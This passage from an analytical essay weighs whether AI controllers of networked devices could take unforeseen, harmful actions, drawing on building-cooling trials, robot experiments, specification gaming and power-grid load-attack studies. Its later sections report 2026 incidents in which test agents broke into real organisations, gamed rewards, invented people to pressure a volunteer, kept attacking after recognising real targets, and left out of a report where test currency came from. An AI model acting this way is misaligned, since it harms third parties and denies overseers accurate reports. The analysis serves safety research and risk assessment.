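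The program's goal was to use as little energy as possible. It could adjust 12 settings, including water temperatures and which machines were on. It had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

Every five minutes, the program generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained readings. The program discarded combinations that it expected to break a limit and chose among the rest. The networks had started from different random weights, so their disagreement gave a measure of uncertainty. Most of the time the program chose the combination with the lowest value of

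predicted energy + *α* × disagreement,

where *α* determines how cautious it is. Occasionally it favoured combinations for which predicted energy *minus* *α* × disagreement was low, in order to learn about settings it knew less well.

Suppose *α* is 1 and the program compares two combinations. The networks predict 100 kilowatts for the first with a disagreement of 2, and 98 kilowatts for the second with a disagreement of 5. The cautious rule gives 102 and 103, so the program chooses the first. The exploratory rule gives 98 and 93, so the program chooses the second, which might turn out better than expected. This caution works only when the networks' predictions differ where they are unreliable. If the networks all share a weakness, like KataGo's with rings, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. In these trials the building's management system also checked each command and could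 change it.

The researchers measured the savings by alternating each day between the program and Trane's rule-based controller. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, the program saved 9 percent on the campus and 13 percent in the mixed-use complex. It kept the sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Trane had tuned that controller beforehand, so the savings over an ordinary installation might be larger.

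Part of the saving came from a method like the one used in Google's data centres. In some conditions the program made the cooling towers work harder to produce colder water. The towers used more electricity, but the chillers ran more efficiently, so the plant used less overall. Luo and colleagues don't claim that this amazed anyone, and it was perhaps foreseeable four years after Fuenffinger's remark. The program also learned to compensate for some slightly inaccurate sensors.

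It saved most in cool weather and at low demand. On hot days with high demand, the equipment was already running near its maximum, so clever choices could save little. Similarly, titotal's handicapped chess program was limited because skill cannot fully replace missing resources.

These results give premise 2 some support. In real buildings, a learning program found better actions than the ones experienced engineers had written into their rules. By the definition used here, it was highly capable within its 12 settings. But its advantage over those rules was around a tenth of the energy bill, much smaller than AlphaGo's advantage over other Go programs.

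### Why the buildings were harder than Go

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the program had to learn from the plants themselves. Each plant produced only about 300 sets of measurements a day.

The old records were of limited use because the rule-based controller had kept many settings constant for months, so the data contained almost no information about the effects of changing them. Networks trained on these records often learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the weather and demand alone. Their predictions were accurate as long as nobody changed the settings, but would have been useless to a program whose only job was to change them. The researchers found the problem by using the networks to predict how energy use would respond to a change such as half a degree in water temperature, and comparing the predictions with what engineers expected.

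The plants also changed during the trials. Dirt and mineral deposits reduced the chillers' efficiency, and cleaning suddenly restored it. Sensors drifted, and recalibration made their readings jump.

The difficulty most relevant to the worry was specifying the constraints. Facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but listing every such situation in advance, in a form a program could use, was much harder. Some attempts produced rules that together allowed no action at all, and others set limits so tight that even the old controller broke them. Researchers and managers had to revise the list as they went.

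This is evidence for a weak version of premise 5 of the original argument. Designers struggle to write down everything they want to exclude. The company with the forty buildings would probably also forget something. A manager would immediately recognise a situation like the old man in the snow, but might never think to list it.

Other industries have begun to use learning controllers. The 2024 review lists a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy developed in 2019 with DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water authority. It is built around a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the turbine. The review also describes a system from the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, that manages cooling at TELUS sites, where cooling accounts for about 40 percent of energy use. However, the 2026 survey relied on Luo and colleagues' trials for evidence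 on commercial cooling, and pointed out that two field experiments are not a broad and lasting deployment.

### Language models and a robot dog

Each controller described so far can do one job. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude can write software for equipment it has never controlled, which makes it harder to predict what it might do with a device.

Some designers respond by not letting the model issue the final command. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents propose defences for gateways, the computers that connect internet-of-things devices to a wider network. A conventional program then chose from a fixed catalogue of ten defences and rejected combinations that conflicted or needed too much computing power. None of the combinations it activated in the tests contained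 a conflict. This shows that the program worked as intended, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the agents' proposals. The experiment used replayed attack traffic and did not move any physical equipment.

In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them experts in robotics, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), that team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

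A human arithmetic error caused the day's most alarming moment. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot followed its instructions exactly and charged toward the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

The robot also had trouble finding the ball. The team had trained its detection program to look for green balls, which worked in testing, but then someone put the green ball on green artificial grass. This was a surprise from error, again caused by a human choice.

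Before the 2025 experiment, the organisers tried Opus 4.1 without human help, and it could not connect to the robot reliably enough to start. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in a follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands, but did not help with the work.

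| | Team without Claude | Team with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model was nearly 19 times as fast as the quicker team on the shared tasks, and its times varied little between three trials. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the people were beginners at robotics and had to learn as they worked. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, a change from failure to success within ten minutes is far too large to be due to these factors alone.

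Opus 4.7 still did not fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but its program was poor at the frequent corrections needed to keep the ball on course, which are like those used to control a pinball or a room's temperature. People steering by hand could make these corrections after some practice. They noticed when the ball rolled off course, worked out how their last command had caused it, and adjusted the next one. A researcher with more experience of robots wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do so too with more time and better supporting software.

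The results of these experiments contain little that resembles move 37. When the model succeeded, it did what people had asked, much faster than they could. It quickly found the best way to connect to the robot's sensors, but other people already knew that way. Its failures came from mistakes, such as choosing an outdated method for detecting the ball, which it then had to work around. None of the experiments shows a language model finding a physical strategy that its designers had not imagined, though a task as simple as fetching a ball gives it few chances to do so.

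In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic and its testing partner, Andon Labs, have since examined how well models can use a flying drone. *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* describes Drone-Bench, a separate benchmark that Andon Labs based on that work, in which agents write the code for a simple surveillance flight.

The robot-dog experiments also show that it is hard to predict what the next model will be able to do. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics, and that the gains came from more general scaling. A property company that connects a language model to its locks and lifts might therefore find in careful tests that the model cannot operate an unfamiliar device, then discover after a routine upgrade that it can.

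## Why an unforeseen action might be a harmful one

Unforeseen actions can be harmless or even useful. Move 37 surprised almost everyone and harmed nobody. Google's cooling program surprised its operators by producing unusually cold water, which saved energy. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate reason why some unforeseen actions would do damage. One reason is chance, since a program that tries enough new things will eventually try a bad one. A stronger reason is that the program's objective may leave out something people care about, and the program can then do better on its objective by sacrificing that thing.

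### Closing the vents

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this argument its best-known form in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the old stories of the genie, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which people get what they ask for instead of what they want. Wiener's 1960 paper had already used the story of the apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot make it stop, and floods the house.

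Suppose one of the forty buildings has an office floor with 50 people on it, and it is 1 degree outside. The company tells the program to keep the floor at 21 degrees for the lowest possible energy cost. The program controls the heating and the supply of fresh air. The figures here are only illustrations. The walls lose 8 kilowatts of heat, and the heating must also warm the fresh air by 20 degrees. If each person gets *v* litres of fresh air per second, then

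heat needed = 8 + 1.2*v* kilowatts.

People breathe out carbon dioxide, which builds up when they get less fresh air. Once the level has settled, its concentration in parts per million (ppm) is roughly

CO₂ = 420 + 5,000 / *v*,

where 420 is the level outdoors.

| Fresh air per person (litres per second) | Heat needed | Temperature | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 kW | 21°C | 920 ppm |
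| 5 | 14 kW | 21°C | 1,420 ppm |
| 2 | 10.4 kW | 21°C | 2,920 ppm |
| 1 | 9.2 kW | 21°C | 5,420 ppm |
| 0 | 8 kW | 21°C | Keeps rising |

The objective covers temperature and cost but omits air quality. Every reduction in fresh air lowers the cost, so the program closes the vents completely, which cuts the heating demand by 60 percent. The thermometers still read 21 degrees, and the company sees only that its bill has fallen.

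If the company adds a limit of 1,000 ppm, each person must get at least 5,000 / 580, or about 8.6 litres of air per second. The heat needed rises to 18.3 kilowatts, and the saving falls from 60 percent to 8 percent. The program still supplies as little air as it is allowed to, but the company has now chosen that minimum.

The company could instead charge the program 0.24 cents an hour for every ppm. If heat costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, each extra litre per second of fresh air costs 12 cents an hour. The part of the total that depends on fresh air is then 12*v* + 1,200 / *v* cents an hour, which is lowest at *v* = 10. The extreme setting is no longer the best one, because the objective now includes the effect of fresh air on both heating cost and air quality.

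Either repair works only as well as the sensor. If the only carbon dioxide sensor is in the corridor, the objective covers only the air there, so the program can ventilate the corridor and shut off the air to the offices.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general result. It describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes a proxy, an objective that rises with only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. As with the vents, the optimiser can increase the proxy by moving any resources that still support an omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts.

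The paper also illustrates how the proxy and people's true interests eventually diverge. In an office with far too much ventilation, cutting the fresh air at first saves money and bothers nobody, and it does harm only as the program cuts further. A mediocre program might never cut that far, so this kind of harm can grow with a program's skill.

*Edge instantiation*, an entry on the vocabulary of AI safety, describes an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiles as possible. The AI makes the tiniest possible smiling faces, because more of them fit. The highest-scoring solutions tend to be extreme, so the problem is worse than an unlucky choice among the meanings of an ambiguous word.

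Russell wrote "often", and there are exceptions. If the paintings in the lobby have no effect on the heating bill, the program has no reason to touch them. A program that controls only the radiators cannot close the vents. Some omitted variables even improve. For example, the offices become quieter when the fans run less.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's claim is less obvious when the objective requires only plausible values. A program that must keep the offices between 20 and 22 degrees with an ordinary energy bill has little reason to use extreme settings. But as the post's title indicates, keeping a variable as steady as possible is also a form of optimisation and can be dangerous. A program that must hold the temperature as close as possible to 21 degrees would benefit from locking the doors, since everyone who comes in lets in cold air.

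The argument also explains why harmful actions tend to be unforeseen. An engineer who foresees closed vents adds a limit on carbon dioxide, and one who foresees locked doors adds a rule about doors. The harmful actions that remain possible are mostly the ones nobody thought of. The argument supports the word "some" in premise 3, but it doesn't show how many unforeseen actions are harmful, or that most of them are.

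### Whether a clever machine would know better

Many people doubt that a highly intelligent machine would close the vents. They argue that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely understand that nobody who asks for cheap heating wants the tenants to go without air. The psychologist Steven Pinker has ridiculed the idea of an AI brilliant enough to overpower humanity that causes havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has focused more on the designers, who he thinks would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

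LeCun's version works for air quality, because any ventilation engineer would include it, but it works less well for variables that nobody thinks to list. The facility managers had this problem in the cooling trials.

The usual reply to Pinker is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. A tax adviser who uses a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, but his clients pay him to lower their tax. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the task it stands for. This is true of a controller that predicts only kilowatts and temperatures, because it has no information about what people want, but it is too strong for a language model, which can explain why an office needs fresh air.

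Language models also restore some of the objection's force. Developers train them on huge amounts of human writing and then to follow instructions as people mean them. Human intentions therefore shape what such a model does as well as what it can describe. If this training worked perfectly, a language model in charge of the vents would leave them open even if its written objective mentioned only cost. But developers also train models on tasks with automatic scores, and these scores can reward behavior that people did not intend.

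### Four tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests typically require an agent to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on Google. Hugging Face, the main victim of OpenAI's agents, runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

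| Test | Task | What the agents did | What the operators had expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Find a weakness in practice software and retrieve the flag | Communicated without permission, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems | The agents would stay isolated from the internet |
| Anthropic, from April | Retrieve a flag in what the instructions called a simulation without internet access | Broke into the systems of three real organisations, in six runs | The agents had no internet access |
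| Google, May | Obtain information from a simulated company | Entered the systems of three real companies, then stopped | The agents had no internet access |
| AISI, July | Retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | The agents would not target real people |

Russell's argument fits these cases well. The score depended on the flag, and who owned the computers that an agent attacked on the way was an omitted variable. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag, and AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid manipulating people. Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Russell had also mentioned a genie twelve years earlier.

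OpenAI names reward hacking, another term for specification gaming, as a primary driver of the Hugging Face breach. The agents were looking for the answers to an exercise, especially to its hardest tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. At AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions for a permitted solution.

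The OpenAI agents also misjudged their objective. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But they had read about the exercise online and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days afterwards. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check, so the later attacks did not raise their scores. By the test for reported surprises, the cheating was a surprise from skill and the later attacks were a surprise from error.

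In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a real volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. AISI says nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic's agents did more damage. In the worst of its three incidents, one gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data.

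### Knowing better and going on

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet after mistaking the internet for a simulation, the kind of elementary blunder that Pinker thought it absurd to expect of a brilliant machine. The model understood the rule, because early in the run it wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet it had reached was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them. Fifteen real systems ran the package.

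Other agents continued even though they had the facts right. In all four of its runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it had entered a real company's system, but it never stopped. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. One OpenAI agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but prioritised the solution. Another waited until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as permission.

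Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an even clearer case from June. An agent needed test currency, which has no monetary value, and found some in a stranger's account. It considered whether using this currency was ethical, decided that the owner had effectively abandoned it, and spent it. The agent did not say in its final report where the currency came from.

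These cases support the reply to Pinker, but other agents behaved as the objection would predict. Some OpenAI agents saw what the group was doing, called it unethical and refused to join. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Google says its model did the same each time. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that, for that reason, Google did not count the incidents as misalignment. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, told the Wall Street Journal that the models were nonetheless carrying out real cyberattacks.

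OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. An agent that acted only to raise its score would probably not have changed so much. But Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its actions.

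Training may also have encouraged the agents to act against intentions they understood. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the breach, it found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the test's limits had become more frequent, and that training had then reinforced them. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained in September that if the scoring program does not detect cheating, it gives the reward anyway, and the agent becomes more likely to cheat next time. Financiarul also describes an agent that downloaded hospital data after a government website had blocked its request. In its notes, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI that graded the work marked some of the answers correct and did not consistently flag the misconduct.

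Developers train models on human intentions as well as on scores, but training on a badly checked score can still teach a model to ignore an intention that it understands. The property company would run the same risk if it trained an agent on heating bills and checked nothing else.

### Foreseeable in kind

Before July, it would have been very hard to predict that agents taking a test at OpenAI would break into Hugging Face, but much easier to predict that agents with a nearly impossible task and a score to earn would look for forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI's account includes a decade-old example, a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them,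 the agent had both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

OpenAI had more specific warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other signs. This account of the earlier weeks comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

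AISI knew that internet access carried a risk but had judged it acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It did not anticipate how far the agents would go, and it had never before seen one try to manipulate real people.

The Google and Anthropic cases are weaker evidence that machines' actions are hard to foresee. In both, the operators had failed to foresee an open internet connection. In Google's test and one of Anthropic's, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company, so an agent ordered to break into a company of that name might be expected to try the real one. The cases are not fully independent, because the same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in both sets of incidents. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes a similar case at Meta, in which Irregular had also left a model with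 internet access by mistake.

In November, ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* called such behaviour predictable. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent optimises for completing its task and does not reliably understand boundaries that an employee would take for granted. METR's catalogue shows that the pattern was visible before the months of incidents, although it is easier to call the behaviour predictable after them.

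It was much harder to foresee how often agents would behave this way. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in twelve. These rates are not comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted attempts as well as successes. But they show that a familiar kind of misconduct can be very rare in one setting and common in another.

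### No valves or locks so far

OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in the autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The incidents involving the hospital data and the test currency both belong to this group. According to Financiarul, OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents at that time. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a model that was supposed to check other agents' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results.

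Anthropic reported further cases in October. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, based on reporting by Bloomberg, describes a model that sent police a false tip about a murder through an online form. Other Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than its earlier ones and says the real consequences were minimal.

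On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that OpenAI suspects this behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation, but is not sure. This case fits the argument about omitted variables less well than the others, because it is unclear what goal the scripts would have served.

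None of these accounts describes an agent operating a physical device such as a valve, a lock or a vehicle. Russell said the same of such incidents at a conference in November: "So far they're occurring in cyberspace." He thought they could easily occur in financial markets too.

The record may be incomplete. Developers found several incidents only months afterwards, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the break-ins. The tasks also gave the agents little reason to move anything in the physical world. Most of the agents were searching computers for information, such as a flag, a dataset or the answer to a test question. By contrast, an agent told to cut a heating bill would have a reason to control the vents.

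## How much harm networked devices could do

An agent with a reason to control the vents can do only as much damage as the vents allow. Premise 4 claims that networked devices would make the harm large or irreversible. Whether that is true depends on four quantities:

- how many devices one command can reach at the same time
- how much energy or force each device controls
- how soon the harm follows, compared with the time people need to notice and stop it
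- whether anyone can undo the effect

| | Devices within reach of one command | What each one controls | Time before harm | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart locks | Thousands, if one company's servers run them | A bolt | Hours on a cold night, minutes in a fire | The bolt, but not an injury |
| Fleet of cars | Thousands | More than a tonne of moving metal | A second or two | No, after a collision |
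| Water plant | A few pumps and valves | The supply of a town | Often hours, because water waits in tanks and pipes | Partly, by flushing the pipes |
| Power grid | Hundreds of thousands of heaters, or a few dozen substations | A few kilowatts per heater, thousands of customers per substation | Seconds | Usually within hours, but days after a total blackout |

The entries are rough, but they show that no single quantity determines how much harm a device could do. A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour carries about 145 kilojoules of energy, the same amount a 3-kilowatt water heater uses in 48 seconds. The car is far more dangerous because it can deliver that energy to one person in a fraction of a second.

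An action that affects many devices may do little harm if people have time to reverse it. If the program in the forty buildings shuts every radiator valve at once, the flats cool over several hours, and a caretaker can open the valves before anyone comes to harm. Releasing the brakes of a single lift could do more harm, because nobody would have time to intervene.

Undoing a command may not undo its effect. A program can unlock entrance halls as fast as it locked them, but by then an old man shut out in the snow may have frostbite.

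### When 100,000 water heaters switch on together

The power grid deserves the closest look because household devices, in large enough numbers, could affect a whole country through it. Suppose a company manages the water heaters in 100,000 homes, and each heater draws 3 kilowatts when on. If each is on for a tenth of the time, independently of the others, about 10,000 are on at once and draw 30 megawatts. The standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95 heaters, so the total almost always stays within 1 megawatt of the average. People actually use more hot water in the morning, but grid operators can forecast that too.

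Now suppose the company's program discovers that electricity becomes cheap at two in the morning and switches on every heater at that second. If all of them were idle the moment before, demand jumps by

100,000 × 3 kilowatts = 300,000 kilowatts = 300 megawatts.

Nothing has gone wrong with any heater, and each household pays less. The danger comes entirely from the timing.

A grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The speed of the generators sets the frequency of the current, which in Britain is normally 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the extra energy comes at first from the generators' own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls by

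(*f* × Δ*P*) / (2 × *E*) hertz per second,

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the missing power and *E* is the energy stored in the rotating machines. According to Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Britain's system operator aims to keep *E* above 96 gigajoules. A jump of 0.3 gigawatts would then lower the frequency by (50 × 0.3) / (2 × 96), or about 0.08 hertz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would leave its normal range, 49.8 to 50.2 hertz, in under three seconds.

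No person could react to the jump that quickly, but the equipment that protects the grid can. Generators raise their output automatically, and some of Britain's reserve batteries reach full power within a second.

Maksud and Lakshminarayana simulated such jumps on a model of Britain's transmission network, with total demand of about 40 gigawatts. They raised the jump until the frequency crossed each of three limits. The number of heaters is the jump divided by 3 kilowatts.

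| Limit | Smallest jump that crosses it | Heaters needed | Smallest jump with 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz, the edge of the normal range | 660 MW | 220,000 | 881 MW |
| 49.5 Hz, the legal limit | 900 MW | 300,000 | 1,174 MW |
| 48.8 Hz, where the grid automatically cuts off some customers | 1,027 MW | 342,000 | 1,541 MW |

The 300-megawatt jump is less than half of what would take the frequency out of its normal range. Even at the last limit, the simulated grid cuts off 5 percent of demand and the frequency recovers. But these thresholds depend on the model's assumption that each generator stores a fixed amount of energy. A real grid would be more sensitive on a windy night when few large generators were running.

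### Why two grid studies disagree

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) reached much more alarming results in *BlackIoT*. They pointed out that grid operators assume in their planning that customers as a group will behave much as they did before in similar conditions. Networked heaters and air conditioners could make that assumption false. The paper considers attacks by criminals, but the same commands would have the same physical effect if they came from a program designed only to lower bills.

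A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick repeated the analysis with a more detailed model of the equipment that protects a grid and found much smaller effects (*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, 2019).

| Study | Simulated grid | Sudden rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small test grid, 315 MW | 30% | Every generator shuts down within 10 seconds |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2004, 18 GW | 1% | One line fails, nobody loses power |
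| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2004, 18 GW | 10% | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008, 21 GW | 1% (210 MW) | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, about 82 GW | 1% (823 MW) | No protection responds |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, about 82 GW | 10% (8,227 MW) | The grid cuts off 5% of demand and stabilises |
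| Huang and colleagues | North American region, about 82 GW | 30% | The grid cuts off as much as 25% of demand and splits into regions, without a blackout |

The result for Poland in 2008 is the most worrying, because 70,000 of the 3-kilowatt heaters would be enough to produce it. It depends on a cascade, in which one line carries too much and disconnects, and its current moves to other lines, which may then overload too. Physical laws determine which lines the current takes, so operators cannot choose them directly. In the 2008 data, more lines were already carrying a large share of their capacity, which may be why the 2004 grid coped so much better with the same percentage.

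One difference between the studies is whether they include under-frequency load shedding, a grid's last defence, in which relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers, though never hospitals, as the frequency falls. Soltan and colleagues left it out of their frequency simulations. Huang and colleagues ran the same small test grid with and without it. After a 15 percent rise in demand, all the generators shut down without load shedding, but with it the grid disconnected 15 percent of demand and every generator and line kept running.

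They also treated overloaded lines differently. In the 2018 simulations a line disconnects as soon as it carries more than its rated capacity. A real line can run above that for a while, because it only heats up and sags. Huang and colleagues disconnect a line when the current *I* exceeds twice its normal limit *L*, and then only after

0.007 / ((*I* / 2*L*)^0.02 − 1) seconds.

By this formula, a line at 2.2 times its limit lasts 3.7 seconds, a line at three times its limit lasts 0.9 seconds, and a line at 1.1 times its limit stays in service. This difference determines how far a cascade spreads, because each line that stays connected carries power that would otherwise shift to its neighbours.

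The remaining dispute is about how well prepared the simulated grids were. Operators must normally run a grid so that it can survive losing any single component, such as its largest power station. The Texas grid, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while a 1 percent rise in its peak demand would be about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues were therefore surprised that a 1 percent rise in demand could black out most of Poland, and concluded that the Polish model did not meet the standard. Soltan and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that extra demand loads the lines in a different pattern from the loss of a power station, so a grid that can survive losing a station may still fail when demand rises.

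For a large and well-run grid, the later study is more convincing. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled existing protections and that their cascades might be the worst case. But Huang and colleagues assume that the protections work, and they note that some past blackouts began when a wrongly configured device failed to act. Even their milder outcome, cutting off 5 percent of the region's demand, would mean disconnecting over 4,000 megawatts of homes and businesses to save the rest.

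Soltan and colleagues also found effects that don't involve a blackout. In the worst case, a 5 percent rise in demand at peak hours made the Polish grid about 20 percent more expensive to run, because the operator had to buy power from costly reserve generators. So a heating program that saved its own customers money could raise everyone else's bills.

They also examined the restart after a blackout, when operators bring the grid back in separate pieces that have little rotating energy. In their small test grid, an unexpected 10 to 20 percent rise in demand during the restart could cause another blackout. A program could plausibly cause such a rise by accident. After a long outage the water in every tank is cold, and a program that restored comfort as fast as possible would turn on all the heaters the moment the power returned. A full restart already takes days, according to Huang and colleagues,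 so mistakes of this kind directly affect whether people can undo the harm.

### Accidents and attacks

Later research has mostly supported the lower estimates of harm for devices spread evenly over a grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, simulated up to 500,000 devices on a model of the New England grid. When the devices were evenly spread, switching them on together caused a blackout in at most about 4 percent of cases. The rate was far higher when an attacker knew where and when the grid was weak.

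That finding suggests that a saboteur is more likely to do harm than a program that causes trouble by accident. Shekari and colleagues tried all 9,139 combinations of three places on the grid and found that only five or six offered an attacker a reasonable chance. Somebody choosing at random would pick one of them about once in 1,800 attempts. A program that is minimising heating bills has no reason to look for weak places, so it would hit one of these combinations only by very bad luck. The places it affected would not be quite random, though, because a company's customers tend to live near each other.

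The concentration of hacked devices also matters in Europe. In *MaDIoT 3.0*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Matanza and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker switching on 500,000 devices of 3 kilowatts each in a simplified model of the European grid. At least one grid protection responded in 12.5 percent of the runs when the devices were in three places, but in none when the same number were spread over six. When the attacker also switched off the region's small solar installations, the rate for six places rose to 38.8 percent, and in the worst run about 15 percent of demand was cut off.

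These percentages don't measure the size of the harm, because Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues counted a run as successful even if it triggered only one protection. Their team's earlier comparison of two grid models, *Confronting the Threat* (2023), warned that a high chance of success need not mean a large effect. It also found that the chance of success differed greatly between the two grids, so a number of heaters that is dangerous on one grid may not be dangerous on another.

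An official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory thought attacks through household devices were unlikely but could become more likely (Route Fifty, 2019). The same article describes a way of rerouting power that would let a model of the New England grid withstand a 9 percent jump in demand, but would make the grid about 6 percent more expensive to run.

All these studies concern the high-voltage network that carries power between regions. An accident in the forty buildings would probably affect local equipment first. Suppose each building has 50 car chargers of 7 kilowatts, and the program starts them all at four in the morning. That adds 350 kilowatts per building. A local transformer that can carry 500 kilowatts and already supplies 250 would then be overloaded by 20 percent. Across all forty buildings the chargers add 14 megawatts, which would hardly affect a national grid.

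Huang and colleagues explain that local power networks usually have no spare routes and aren't required to keep working when a single component fails. A failure there typically leaves a neighbourhood without power, and crews can repair it more easily than restart a whole grid. So if a program that controls a building causes an accident, it will most likely be a small one, and the studies of national blackouts are little help in estimating how often that would happen.

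### Thirty substations

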